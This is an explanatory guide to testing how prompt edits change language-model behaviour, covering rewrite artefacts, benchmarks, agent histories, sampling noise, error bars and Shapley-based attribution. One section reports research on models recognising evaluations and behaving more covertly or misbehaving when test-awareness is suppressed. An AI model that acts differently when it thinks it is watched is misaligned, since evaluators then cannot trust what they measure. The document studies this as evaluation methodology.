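A model asked to rewrite a text tends to change more than the analyst requested, even when the instruction is clear. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos, whatever else it was asked to change. An analyst who reads the rewrites can see whether the intended change happened, but is more likely to miss small changes in grammar or tone.

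Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites with each other. Let $\mathrm{Re}(x, w)$ be a rewrite of text $x$ that has a certain attribute if $w = 1$ and lacks it if $w = 0$. For a text that starts with the attribute, the usual comparison is

$$R(x) - R(\mathrm{Re}(x, 0)),$$

where $R$ is the model's score. The double rewrite uses

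$$R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(x, 0), 1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(x, 0)).$$

Both texts in the second formula have been through the rewriter, so its habitual corrections cancel out.

They demonstrated this on a reward model, which scores replies to help developers train other models. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel shouldn't affect the score. One review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite, as is usual, would therefore suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the error in the single-rewrite estimate grew as they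 added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The method assumes that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that they add to the score independently of the attribute. The first assumption fails if, for example, the rewriter adds slang when making a prompt rude but leaves the slang in when making it polite again. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models and a sentiment classifier, whereas a what-if test would use the behaviour rate as $R$. Since a rate cannot exceed 100%, the second assumption is likely to fail when the rate is close to that limit.

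Even if an analyst doesn't use the double-rewrite estimate, the second rewrite is a useful check. It should have the same attribute as the original prompt, so if the two prompts produce clearly different behaviour rates, the rewriter has changed something else that matters. The check requires one more batch of queries. The double-rewrite estimate applies to prompts in the rewriter's tidy style, and real users' prompts may be messier.

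### Testing edits against a known answer

To tell whether a method estimates an effect correctly, researchers need examples where they already know the effect. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) provides such examples for restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers changed the description of the food, service, ambiance or noise in 2,299 real reviews and kept everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people checked each one, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal. Many edits required extensive rewriting, so changing one aspect of a text can mean changing many of its words.

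People also rated every text from one to five stars. Changing the food from bad to good raised their average rating by 1.84 stars, and changing the noise from bad to good raised it by 0.72. The same changes raised the average prediction of BERT, a small language model that the researchers had trained to predict the ratings, by 1.90 and 0.75 stars. Service had a larger effect on BERT's predictions than on people's ratings, at 1.42 stars compared with 0.98.

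Abraham and colleagues then tested how well existing explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the edited reviews. Most did worse than a simple form of matching, which finds another real review with the desired combination of qualities and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. One method tied with matching on the direction of the effects, but none beat it. The models were small classifiers, so the ranking may not hold for today's chat models, but the result favours direct tests over indirect estimates of a concept's effect.

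Later work on CEBaB found that edits written by language models gave better estimates than matching. Toker and colleagues found the opposite on LIBERTy, their successor benchmark, which covers job applications, descriptions of symptoms and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. The average error, where zero is perfect, was 0.55 for model-written edits and 0.34 for the best form of matching. They attribute this to CEBaB's use of human edits as the correct answer, since language models are good at imitating those edits. LIBERTy instead uses texts generated from its causal model as the correct answer.

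Matching is worth considering when an analyst has many real prompts, but the version that performed best needed a model trained on labelled examples from the same task. LIBERTy's correct answers are also synthetic, because GPT-4o wrote the texts.

LIBERTy also shows that a result from one task may not carry over to another. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o responded relatively little to demographic details, probably because of its safety training. That holds for gender and age in both tasks that included them. But when predicting workplace violence, GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than any of the other four models did.

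### Editing an agent's history

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, for example by running searches or editing files. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe the process with two equations:

$$A_t = f_A(S_t, U_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, A_t, V_t).$$

The agent's action $A_t$ depends on its current situation $S_t$ and on chance, $U_t$. The next situation depends on the current one, the action and further chance events, $V_t$. An edit at step 2 can therefore change the action at step 2, which changes the situation at step 3, and so on.

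Editing one message can easily make the history contradict itself. Suppose the analyst changes a search result from 42 files to none, but leaves a later message in which the agent mentions the 42 files. The model may then react to the contradiction instead of the new search result. The analyst can correct every later mention or regenerate everything after the edit. Regenerating also requires running the tools again, because the agent may no longer take the actions that produced the recorded results.

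Actions can also be hard to compare. Pona and colleagues give the example of a text adventure in which the player chooses from numbered options. When the agent meets a bear, it picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. An evaluator that compares option numbers would count a second choice of 2 as the same behaviour, although the agent has gone from cautious to bold. The evaluator should therefore classify actions by what they mean in context.

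The same idea lets Pona and colleagues estimate how an agent that hid from the bear would have responded to the lion. They classify the observed action as cautious, estimate how likely the agent is to be cautious in the new scene, and adjust the probabilities of its options to match. Suppose the agent would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the agent is certain to stay cautious, the probability of option 2 drops to zero, and those of options 1 and 3 rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

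The method needs only sampled replies, so it works on closed models. In tests on text games, short biographies and Reddit comments, it preserved the meaning of the original action better than a token-by-token method. It was designed to do this, so the result does not show that its predictions about individual runs are correct. Those predictions also depend on the categories the analyst chooses. Resampling the agent's actions is enough to measure how an edit changes the behaviour rate.

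### Realistic prompts and models that recognise a test

Even a carefully controlled edit can produce a prompt that no user would send. The test then measures how the model responds to strange text, which may differ from how it responds in normal use. An artificial prompt may also reveal that it is part of a test.

Recent models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest, so models released since then are probably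 even better.

These scores show what models can do when asked. They don't show whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic saw a similar effect when it altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations so that the model mentioned tests less. In some cases, the model became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

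By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can be good at one and not the other. This may help explain the disagreement.

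*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that studies also link models' spontaneous mentions of testing to more refusals and better safety scores. This is only a correlation, and an obviously harmful request could cause both the mention and the refusal. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

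The most direct danger in a what-if test is that one version of the prompt looks more like a test than the other. An analyst can check this by adapting Li and colleagues' method. The analyst first collects the replies, so that the check can't influence them, then shows the model each transcript in a new query and asks whether it comes from an evaluation or from real use. Li and colleagues used up to five questions per model and found that the best ones differed between models, so the analyst should first try the questions on transcripts whose origin is known. If the model labels the edited version a test much more often than the original, the difference in behaviour could be due to the model recognising the test.

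The source of the text can affect this check. Li and colleagues found that every model they compared rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini models. If another model wrote the earlier replies in only one version of a conversation, that difference alone could shift the result.

The analyst can also check the replies and any reasoning summaries for signs that the model recognised a test. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts tentative remarks such as "this might be a test", as well as comments about a simulated environment. The analyst should apply the same guide to the replies from both versions of the prompt. The absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise a test, because it may do so without mentioning it.

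Even if both versions look equally like a test, a model that behaves cautiously whenever it suspects a test may give the same answer to both, which would hide the effect of the edit. The analyst can check by repeating the comparison in a more realistic setting, for example by putting both versions inside a real customer's email with its usual clutter. If changing an applicant's gender lowers the approval rate by 2 points in the bare prompt and by 15 in the email, the bare prompt was probably hiding most of the effect. The model may have recognized the bare prompt as a test, but the extra text in the email could also explain the difference. Adding the line "this is a test" to both emails helps separate these explanations. If the gap shrinks again, recognition is the more likely cause.

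## Telling a real change from sampling noise

An analyst who sends the same prompt in two batches of 30 will usually get a different behaviour rate from each batch. To attribute a difference to an edit, the analyst has to show that it is larger than chance alone would usually produce.

### Why the same prompt gives different replies

Most of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens, because a different token early in a reply can change everything after it.

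At a temperature of zero that choice is no longer random, so every reply should be identical, but in practice they often differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different replies when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 replies were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

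The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. The probabilities behind one user's reply therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

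When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift in their probabilities can change which one a model picks. In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four open-weight models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across those combinations. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write a lot before they answer.

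Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), such routines can still give different results on different processor designs. Only the company running the server can install the rewritten routines. Some APIs let customers set a random seed, but according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a seed controls the sampling and not the arithmetic.

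Setting the temperature to zero would be a poor way to remove noise even if it removed all of it. Suppose a model must answer A or B, and an edit raises the probability of A from 10% to 45%. At temperature zero, the model answers B both times, so the edit seems to do nothing. Another edit that raises the probability from 49% to 51% seems to change every answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, unless the analyst wants to study the model at the lower temperature.

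### The error bar on a difference

Suppose the original prompt has a behaviour rate of $\hat r$ in $n$ replies, and the edited prompt has a rate of $\hat r'$ in $n'$ replies. Chance affects the two batches independently, so their variances add:

$$\Delta = \hat r' - \hat r, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \frac{\hat r'(1-\hat r')}{n'}}.$$

The usual 95% confidence interval is $\Delta \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}(\Delta)$. In the randomNum test, the error appeared in 26 of 30 replies before the edit and 1 of 30 after it. The standard error is 7.0 percentage points, so the interval is a fall of 70 to 97 points.

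This interval relies on a normal approximation, which works well for large samples and moderate rates but badly near 0% or 100%. For the rate of 1 in 30 alone, the interval runs from −3% to 10%, although a rate cannot be negative. For 0 in 30, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although 30 replies cannot prove that the behaviour never occurs.

A score interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of the observed rate. It includes every candidate that would make the observed count unsurprising. An exact interval does the same with binomial probabilities, without approximation. For 1 in 30, the score interval is 0.6% to 17%, and for 0 in 30 it is 0% to 11%. Combining the score intervals for the two randomNum rates by Newcombe's method gives a fall of 62 to 92 percentage points. The edit clearly worked by either calculation, but the normal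 approximation made the effect look larger than the data justify.

### How many replies a test needs

Before sampling, the analyst should decide what size of effect would matter. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of that size if it exists. For true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, the number of replies needed for each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

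For a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84.

| Original rate | Edited rate | Replies per version |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | about 15 |
| 50% | 80% | about 39 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 50% | 60% | about 390 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of replies needed, because the difference is squared in the denominator. A 10-point change is also harder to detect near 50%, where replies vary most, than near 0%. These figures are approximate, and an exact test needs a few more than 15 replies in the first case.

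With five replies per version, only an almost complete reversal is statistically significant. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, the difference between 5 of 5 and 1 of 5 is just significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.048$), but the difference between 5 of 5 and 2 of 5 is not ($p = 0.17$). If an edit moves the true rate from 25% to 75%, a test with five replies per version will find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. A behaviour that occurs in 20% of replies will also be completely absent from a batch of five about a third of the time.

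With 30 replies per version and an original rate of 50%, a test has 80% power to detect a change of about 34 points. Karvonen and colleagues allowed for this when they turned their experiments into true and false claims. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 points, counted it as not changing the behaviour if the rate moved by 15 or less, and left out everything in between. At a 50% rate, an edit with no effect would produce a 50-point gap about once in 7,000 tests. For training data they sampled only 10 replies per version to save money, which raises the chance of that false alarm to about one in 24.

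### More replies or more prompts

These calculations apply to a single pair of prompts. Sampling more replies to that pair makes the estimate of the effect more precise, but doesn't show whether the effect holds for other prompts. For example, adding "I'm a nurse" might make answers about headaches more technical but have a weaker effect, or none, on answers about diet.

Miller separates the two sources of variation. Adapted to a what-if test with $m$ prompts and $K$ replies to each version, his formula becomes

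$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\delta_i) + \frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2}{K}\right),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the true effect in prompt $i$, and $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ are the average variances between replies to the same original or edited prompt. Raising $K$ shrinks only the second term, while raising $m$ shrinks both.

In one of Miller's examples, the behaviour rates for a type of prompt are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and an analyst estimates the average from 100 replies. The standard error is 5 points with one reply to each of 100 prompts, 10 points with 10 replies to each of 10 prompts, and 29 points with all 100 replies to one prompt. The analyst who uses one prompt won't notice the larger error, because the formula for a single prompt gives a standard error of at most 5 points.

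For a general claim, it is therefore better to collect a few replies to each of many prompts than many replies to a few. The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample from a larger set, so the analyst should say what that set is. For example, prompts drawn at random from a month of customer questions support a claim about that month's questions. The claim has to be much narrower if the analyst chose the prompts because the edit seemed likely to work on them.

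Each edited prompt has an original to compare it with, and the analysis should use this pairing. Here is an invented example with four prompts:

| Prompt | Original rate | Edited rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| 2 | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| 3 | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| 4 | 20% | 12% | 8 points |

The average fall is 10 points. Comparing the two columns of rates without pairing them gives this average a standard error of 22 points, because the prompts differ so much from one another. Using the fall for each prompt instead gives a standard error of only 1.2 points. With four prompts, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 6 to 14 points. Pairing helps whenever prompts with high rates before the edit also tend to have high rates after it. If the rates vary equally in both versions, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance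 of the average fall.

Clustering has the opposite effect. Ten applications that share a template and differ only in the name are not ten independent prompts, because a quirk of the template affects them all. For $n$ scores $s_{i,c}$ in clusters $c$, with overall average $\bar s$, Miller gives the corrected standard error as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

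The extra term grows when scores in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correction raised the standard error for one of Anthropic's models from 0.44 to 1.34. In a what-if test, the scores are the differences between the two versions. Replies to the same prompt also form a cluster, so 30 replies to each of 10 prompts are not 300 independent observations.

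With a large enough sample of replies, almost any edit has a statistically significant effect. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, note that replies to two prompts with the same meaning can fail a standard test of equality. They propose building the paraphrase control into the test by comparing the edit with a set of harmless rewordings. Karvonen and colleagues also found that trivial edits could change the hero of a generated story from Sarah to Anna, and they used a judge model to filter out such cases.

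### When the evaluator makes mistakes

So far the calculations have assumed that the evaluator is always right. Suppose it recognises the behaviour in a share $s$ of the replies that contain it, and wrongly reports it in a share $f$ of those that don't. If the true rate is $p$, the measured rate is on average

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both versions, the measured difference is $(s-f)$ times the true one. With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a true change of 50 points appears as 40. The analyst would underestimate a real effect but would not see one where none existed. Detecting the smaller measured difference also takes about 56% more replies.

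The problem is more serious when an edit changes how often the evaluator errs. Suppose an edit makes replies more tentative without changing what they recommend, and the judge model often misses tentative recommendations. The true recommendation rate is 80% in both versions and the judge's false-positive rate $f$ is 0.05, but its sensitivity $s$ falls from 0.95 to 0.70. The measured rate then drops from 77% to 57%. Collecting more replies would only make the analyst more confident in this false effect.

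To check for this, a person can label a random sample of replies from each version without knowing which version they came from or what the judge decided. The analyst can then estimate $s$ and $f$ separately for the two versions and recover the true rates with

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

The corrected rates have wider error bars because $s$ and $f$ are estimates too. If a person finds the behaviour in 100 replies and the judge caught it in 90 of them, the standard error of $s$ is 3 percentage points. When the measured effect is very large, $s$ and $f$ can be less precise. The judge's mistakes alone could explain a drop from 26 errors in 30 replies to 1 only if it missed nearly every error after the edit, and anyone reading a few of the replies would notice that.

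### Comparing replies without a yes/no question

An analyst who doesn't yet know what to look for may want to test whether an edit changes the replies at all. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a method for this, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), which estimates how much the replies depend on each token in a prompt. It needs the prompt, repeated access to the target model, and an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

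1. **Replace.** DBSA replaces one token with several near neighbours, meaning tokens whose embeddings are close to its own.
2. **Sample.** It collects replies to the original prompt and to each altered one.
3. **Compare.** It embeds the replies and calculates how similar they are in pairs. Pairs of replies to the original prompt show how much the replies vary anyway, which gives the null distribution. Pairs with one reply from each prompt show how similar the two batches are to each other.
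4. **Score.** It summarises the comparison as an energy distance and calculates a p-value, the probability of a distance at least that large if the replacement had no effect.
5. **Repeat.** It does the same for every token, averages the results over the neighbours, and shades the tokens in the prompt by importance.

The energy distance is twice the average distance between replies from different batches, minus the average distances within each batch. It has the same form as the statistic Gao and colleagues used to detect a changed endpoint, but it compares meanings instead of matching tokens. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" would therefore count as nearly the same reply.

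In a legal example, the model's advice depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, so a dark shade alone doesn't show that a word matters. Token rankings also fluctuated with few replies and stabilized as the number grew. Averaging p-values over neighbours is another weakness, because the average no longer has a p-value's usual meaning. DBSA is best for deciding what to test next.

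*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test for a single chosen edit, which can be any change to the prompt. Like Gao and colleagues' test, it compares the observed difference between the original and edited prompts' replies with the differences between random splits of the pooled replies, which takes no further queries. The test has to shuffle the replies rather than their similarity scores, because scores that share a reply are not independent.

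One experiment placed instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a health question. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles changed the replies significantly, but "comedian" did. The effect sizes were 0.20 to 0.25 for the medical roles and 0.32 for the comedian, on a scale where identical distributions score zero. Small samples produce a positive score even when nothing has changed, so the analyst has to compare each score with those from the shuffled splits.

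A significant result shows that the meaning of the replies changed, but not how. A non-significant result may mean that the embedding model missed a difference, for example by giving a correct dose and a dangerous one similar embeddings. The analyst still has to read the replies, turn any apparent difference into a yes/no question, and test that question on new replies.

### Trying many edits

An analyst who tests every token in a prompt, or simply tries one idea after another, will eventually find an effect by luck. If $m$ independent edits do nothing and each test has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the probability of at least one false alarm is

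$$1-(1-\alpha)^m.$$

Karvonen and colleagues' pipeline ran 5 to 15 experiments per behaviour. If no edit has a real effect and each is tested independently at $\alpha = 0.05$, the probability of at least one false positive is 23% for 5 edits and 54% for 15.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 15 edits each one needs a p-value below 0.0033. Keeping the same power then takes about 80% more replies. In the experiment with roles, eight roles would lower the threshold to 0.00625. GPT-4's comedian result passes, with a p-value below 0.001, but "robot from the future" for GPT-3.5 does not, because its p-value is between 0.01 and 0.05. The number of tests should include edits the analyst tried and dropped. Holm's method, which sets a less strict threshold for each p-value after the smallest, gives the same protection against false positives with somewhat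 more power.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but doesn't correct the estimated size of an effect. The largest measured effect is probably due in part to chance. Suppose 15 edits all do nothing to a behaviour with a 50% rate, and the analyst samples 30 replies to each. On average, the edit with the lowest measured rate will appear to reduce the behaviour by 16 percentage points.

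The remedy is to choose the most promising edit, write down the prediction, and collect fresh replies to both the original and the edited prompt. Only these new replies should count towards the reported effect. Because the analyst is now running a single test, the ordinary 5% threshold applies. Fresh replies to the original prompt are necessary because analysts usually compare all their edits with the same batch of replies to it. If the behaviour was unusually common in that batch, every edit will seem to have reduced it.

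Checking the p-value after every few replies and stopping once it falls below 0.05 also raises the false alarm rate, unless the analyst uses a method designed for early stopping.

### Sharing the random draws

Pairing prompts removes the variation between prompts, but not the luck of the draw in each reply. In principle, an analyst could remove much of that too by using the same random numbers for both versions. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are the outcomes for a pair of replies,

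$$\mathrm{Var}(Y'-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Y') + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Y').$$

With separate draws the covariance is zero. With shared draws it is usually positive, so the difference varies less.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a sampler that can do this. At each step it adds a random number $U_t$ from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of each token $t$, then picks the token with the highest total:

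$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t\,\{\log p_t + U_t\}.$$

This gives every token its correct probability. It also saves the state of the random number generator at each position in the reply, so the same $U_t$ can be reused after an edit. For example, say A had a probability of 0.6, B had 0.4, and the sampler picked A. If the edit raises A to 0.7, the sampler will pick A again. Another token can replace the original choice only if the edit multiplied its probability by a larger factor than the original choice's.

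In the earlier example, an edit raises the probability of answering A from 0.30 to 0.36. With separate draws and 100 replies per version, the standard error was 6.6 points. With shared draws, the answer changes in only about 6 of the 100 pairs, always from B to A, and the standard error falls to 2.4 points. The analyst would need about an eighth as many replies as with separate draws to get the same precision.

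The reduction in queries is probably smaller for long replies. Once the two replies differ by a token, the model computes different probabilities for everything that follows, so sharing the random draws does less and less to keep the replies alike. Chatzi and colleagues designed the method to show how a particular reply would have continued after a change, not to reduce queries. They also warn that top-k and top-p sampling can break the guarantee that the original token stays the same when an edit favours it.

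The sampler requires control over how the software turns probabilities into tokens, so it was run on two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral-8B. A seed setting on a closed API doesn't provide this control. Even with the same seed, including part of an earlier reply in the conversation may change which random number is used at each position. An analyst could run the sampler on their own computer if the API returned the probability of every possible next token, but this would take one request per token. Closed APIs don't return that full list, and some no longer accept even a temperature setting, so analysts of closed models have to reduce noise by using more prompts and collecting more replies.

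## Finding which parts of a prompt matter with few queries

Testing one edit can take dozens of replies, and a long prompt has many parts to edit. An analyst who doesn't know where to start needs a way to score all the parts. Such a score, called an attribution, measures how much a segment (a word, phrase or sentence) or a combination of segments influences the outcome.

### Removing one segment at a time

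The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each segment in turn and records how far the behaviour rate falls. A prompt with $n$ segments needs $n+1$ batches of replies, one for the full prompt and one for each removal.

Problems arise when two segments contain the same information. In an invented example, loosely based on the medical question that Cheng and colleagues used, the prompt contains three sentences ("The patient is pregnant", "The patient is at 22 weeks gestation" and "The patient has burning on urination") and a request for a suitable antibiotic. The behaviour being tested is recommending nitrofurantoin.

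| Sentences kept | Behaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Pregnant | 0% |
| 22 weeks | 0% |
| Burning | 30% |
| Pregnant, 22 weeks | 0% |
| Pregnant, burning | 90% |
| 22 weeks, burning | 90% |
| All three | 90% |

Removing the sentence with "pregnant" leaves the rate at 90%, because the model can still infer the pregnancy from "22 weeks gestation". Removing only the "22 weeks" sentence also leaves it at 90%. Leave-one-out therefore gives both sentences a score of zero, and the analyst might conclude that the pregnancy is irrelevant, even though removing both would cut the rate to 30%.

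Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. Suppose a behaviour appears only when two segments are both present. Removing either segment eliminates the behaviour, so each gets a score of 100 points, although there are only 100 points to explain.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. Here the segments are the players and the behaviour rate is the payoff. Imagine adding the segments to an empty prompt in a random order and noting how much each one raises the rate when it arrives. A segment's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

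$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $n$ segments, $S$ is a combination that doesn't include segment $i$, and $v(S)$ is the behaviour rate when the prompt contains only $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in $S$ come before $i$.

Three sentences can be added to the prompt in six orders. "Pregnant" raises the rate only when it is added after "burning" and before "22 weeks", which happens in one of the six. It adds 60 points in that order and none in the others, so its Shapley value, the average over all six, is 10 points. "22 weeks" also gets 10, and "burning" gets 70.

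*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes the guarantees that make this method attractive. The values add up to the difference between the full prompt's rate and the empty prompt's. Segments that contribute equally to every combination get equal values, and a segment that never changes the rate gets zero. But a Shapley value doesn't predict the result of a particular edit. For example, "pregnant" has a value of 10 points, but deleting it from the full prompt doesn't change the rate.

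The exact calculation requires the behaviour rate for every combination of segments, and each additional segment doubles the number of combinations. Fourteen segments give $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ combinations, which would take 81,920 queries at five replies each. Twenty-six segments give $2^{26}$, or about 67 million combinations. Many combinations of single words are also ungrammatical, so whole sentences usually make better segments.

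Random replies can also keep the values from adding up. The formula uses the rate for each combination several times, sometimes adding it and sometimes subtracting it, and if the analyst collects new replies each time, the sampling errors don't cancel. Naudot and colleagues fix this by storing one result per combination and reusing it. They warn that a stored reply can make the model seem less random than it is. Storing a rate estimated from several replies reduces that risk, and the values still add up.

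They also propose an approximation that needs fewer queries. It calculates Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring segments, keeps everything outside the window in the prompt, and slides the window along. They tested it on GPT-4.1 mini with prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease, and scored each reply by how closely it resembled the reply to the full prompt. A window of three symptoms came closer to the full Shapley calculation than leave-one-out did. With ten symptoms, it needs at most 64 combinations instead of 1,024. However, the window can miss redundant segments that are far apart. If "pregnant" is in the first sentence and "22 weeks" is in the ninth, the prompt still contains one whenever the other is removed, so both score zero again.

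### Estimating the scores by regression

An analyst can also test a random sample of combinations and fit a formula to the results. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016 for classifiers, works this way. Each sampled version of the prompt has a mask, a list of ones and zeros that records which segments stay and which go. If $z_{ji}$ is 1 when mask $j$ keeps segment $i$, and $v_j$ is the measured behaviour rate, LIME chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

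$$\sum_j w_j\Bigl(v_j - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_{ji}\Bigr)^2, \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_j^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the attribution for segment $i$. The distance $d_j$ measures how much the masked prompt differs from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, so versions close to the original get the most weight. The fitted formula is a surrogate, a model that takes less compute to run and is used in place of the target model.

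Lundberg and Lee combined this approach with Shapley values in a framework called SHAP, as *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) recounts. Their KernelSHAP method fits the same kind of formula but gives a mask that keeps $s$ of the $n$ segments the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the full and empty prompts, so the formula has to match both exactly. If the analyst tests every mask, the coefficients equal the Shapley values, which are 10, 10 and 70 points for the table above. Testing only a sample of masks gives estimates of them. The weights are much larger for prompts that are nearly complete or nearly empty. With 14 segments, a mask that removes one segment has 924 times the weight of a mask that removes seven.

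Regression uses noisy replies more efficiently than leave-one-out because each reply provides information about every segment. Suppose an analyst has about 530 queries to test 14 segments. With leave-one-out, the analyst can send each of 15 versions of the prompt 35 times, which gives each score a standard error of up to 12 percentage points. If the analyst instead sends 530 random masks, each keeping any given segment with probability one half, and fits an unweighted regression, the standard error is about 4 points.

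Leave-one-out measures what a segment adds to the full prompt, while the unweighted regression measures what it adds on average to prompts missing about half their text. With 14 segments, 94% of the masks remove 4 to 10 segments. A segment with a high regression score may therefore matter little in the full prompt that users send.

### Finding interactions

A formula that adds up separate scores can't represent redundancy. In the antibiotic example, "pregnant" and "22 weeks" each add 60 points alone to a prompt that already mentions burning, but together they add only 60. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one segment depends on whether another is present. Testing every interaction soon becomes impractical, because 100 segments have 4,950 pairs and over 75 million groups of five.

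Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, search for the few interactions that matter. They describe the model's output with Fourier coefficients, one for each combination of segments $T$:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S).$$

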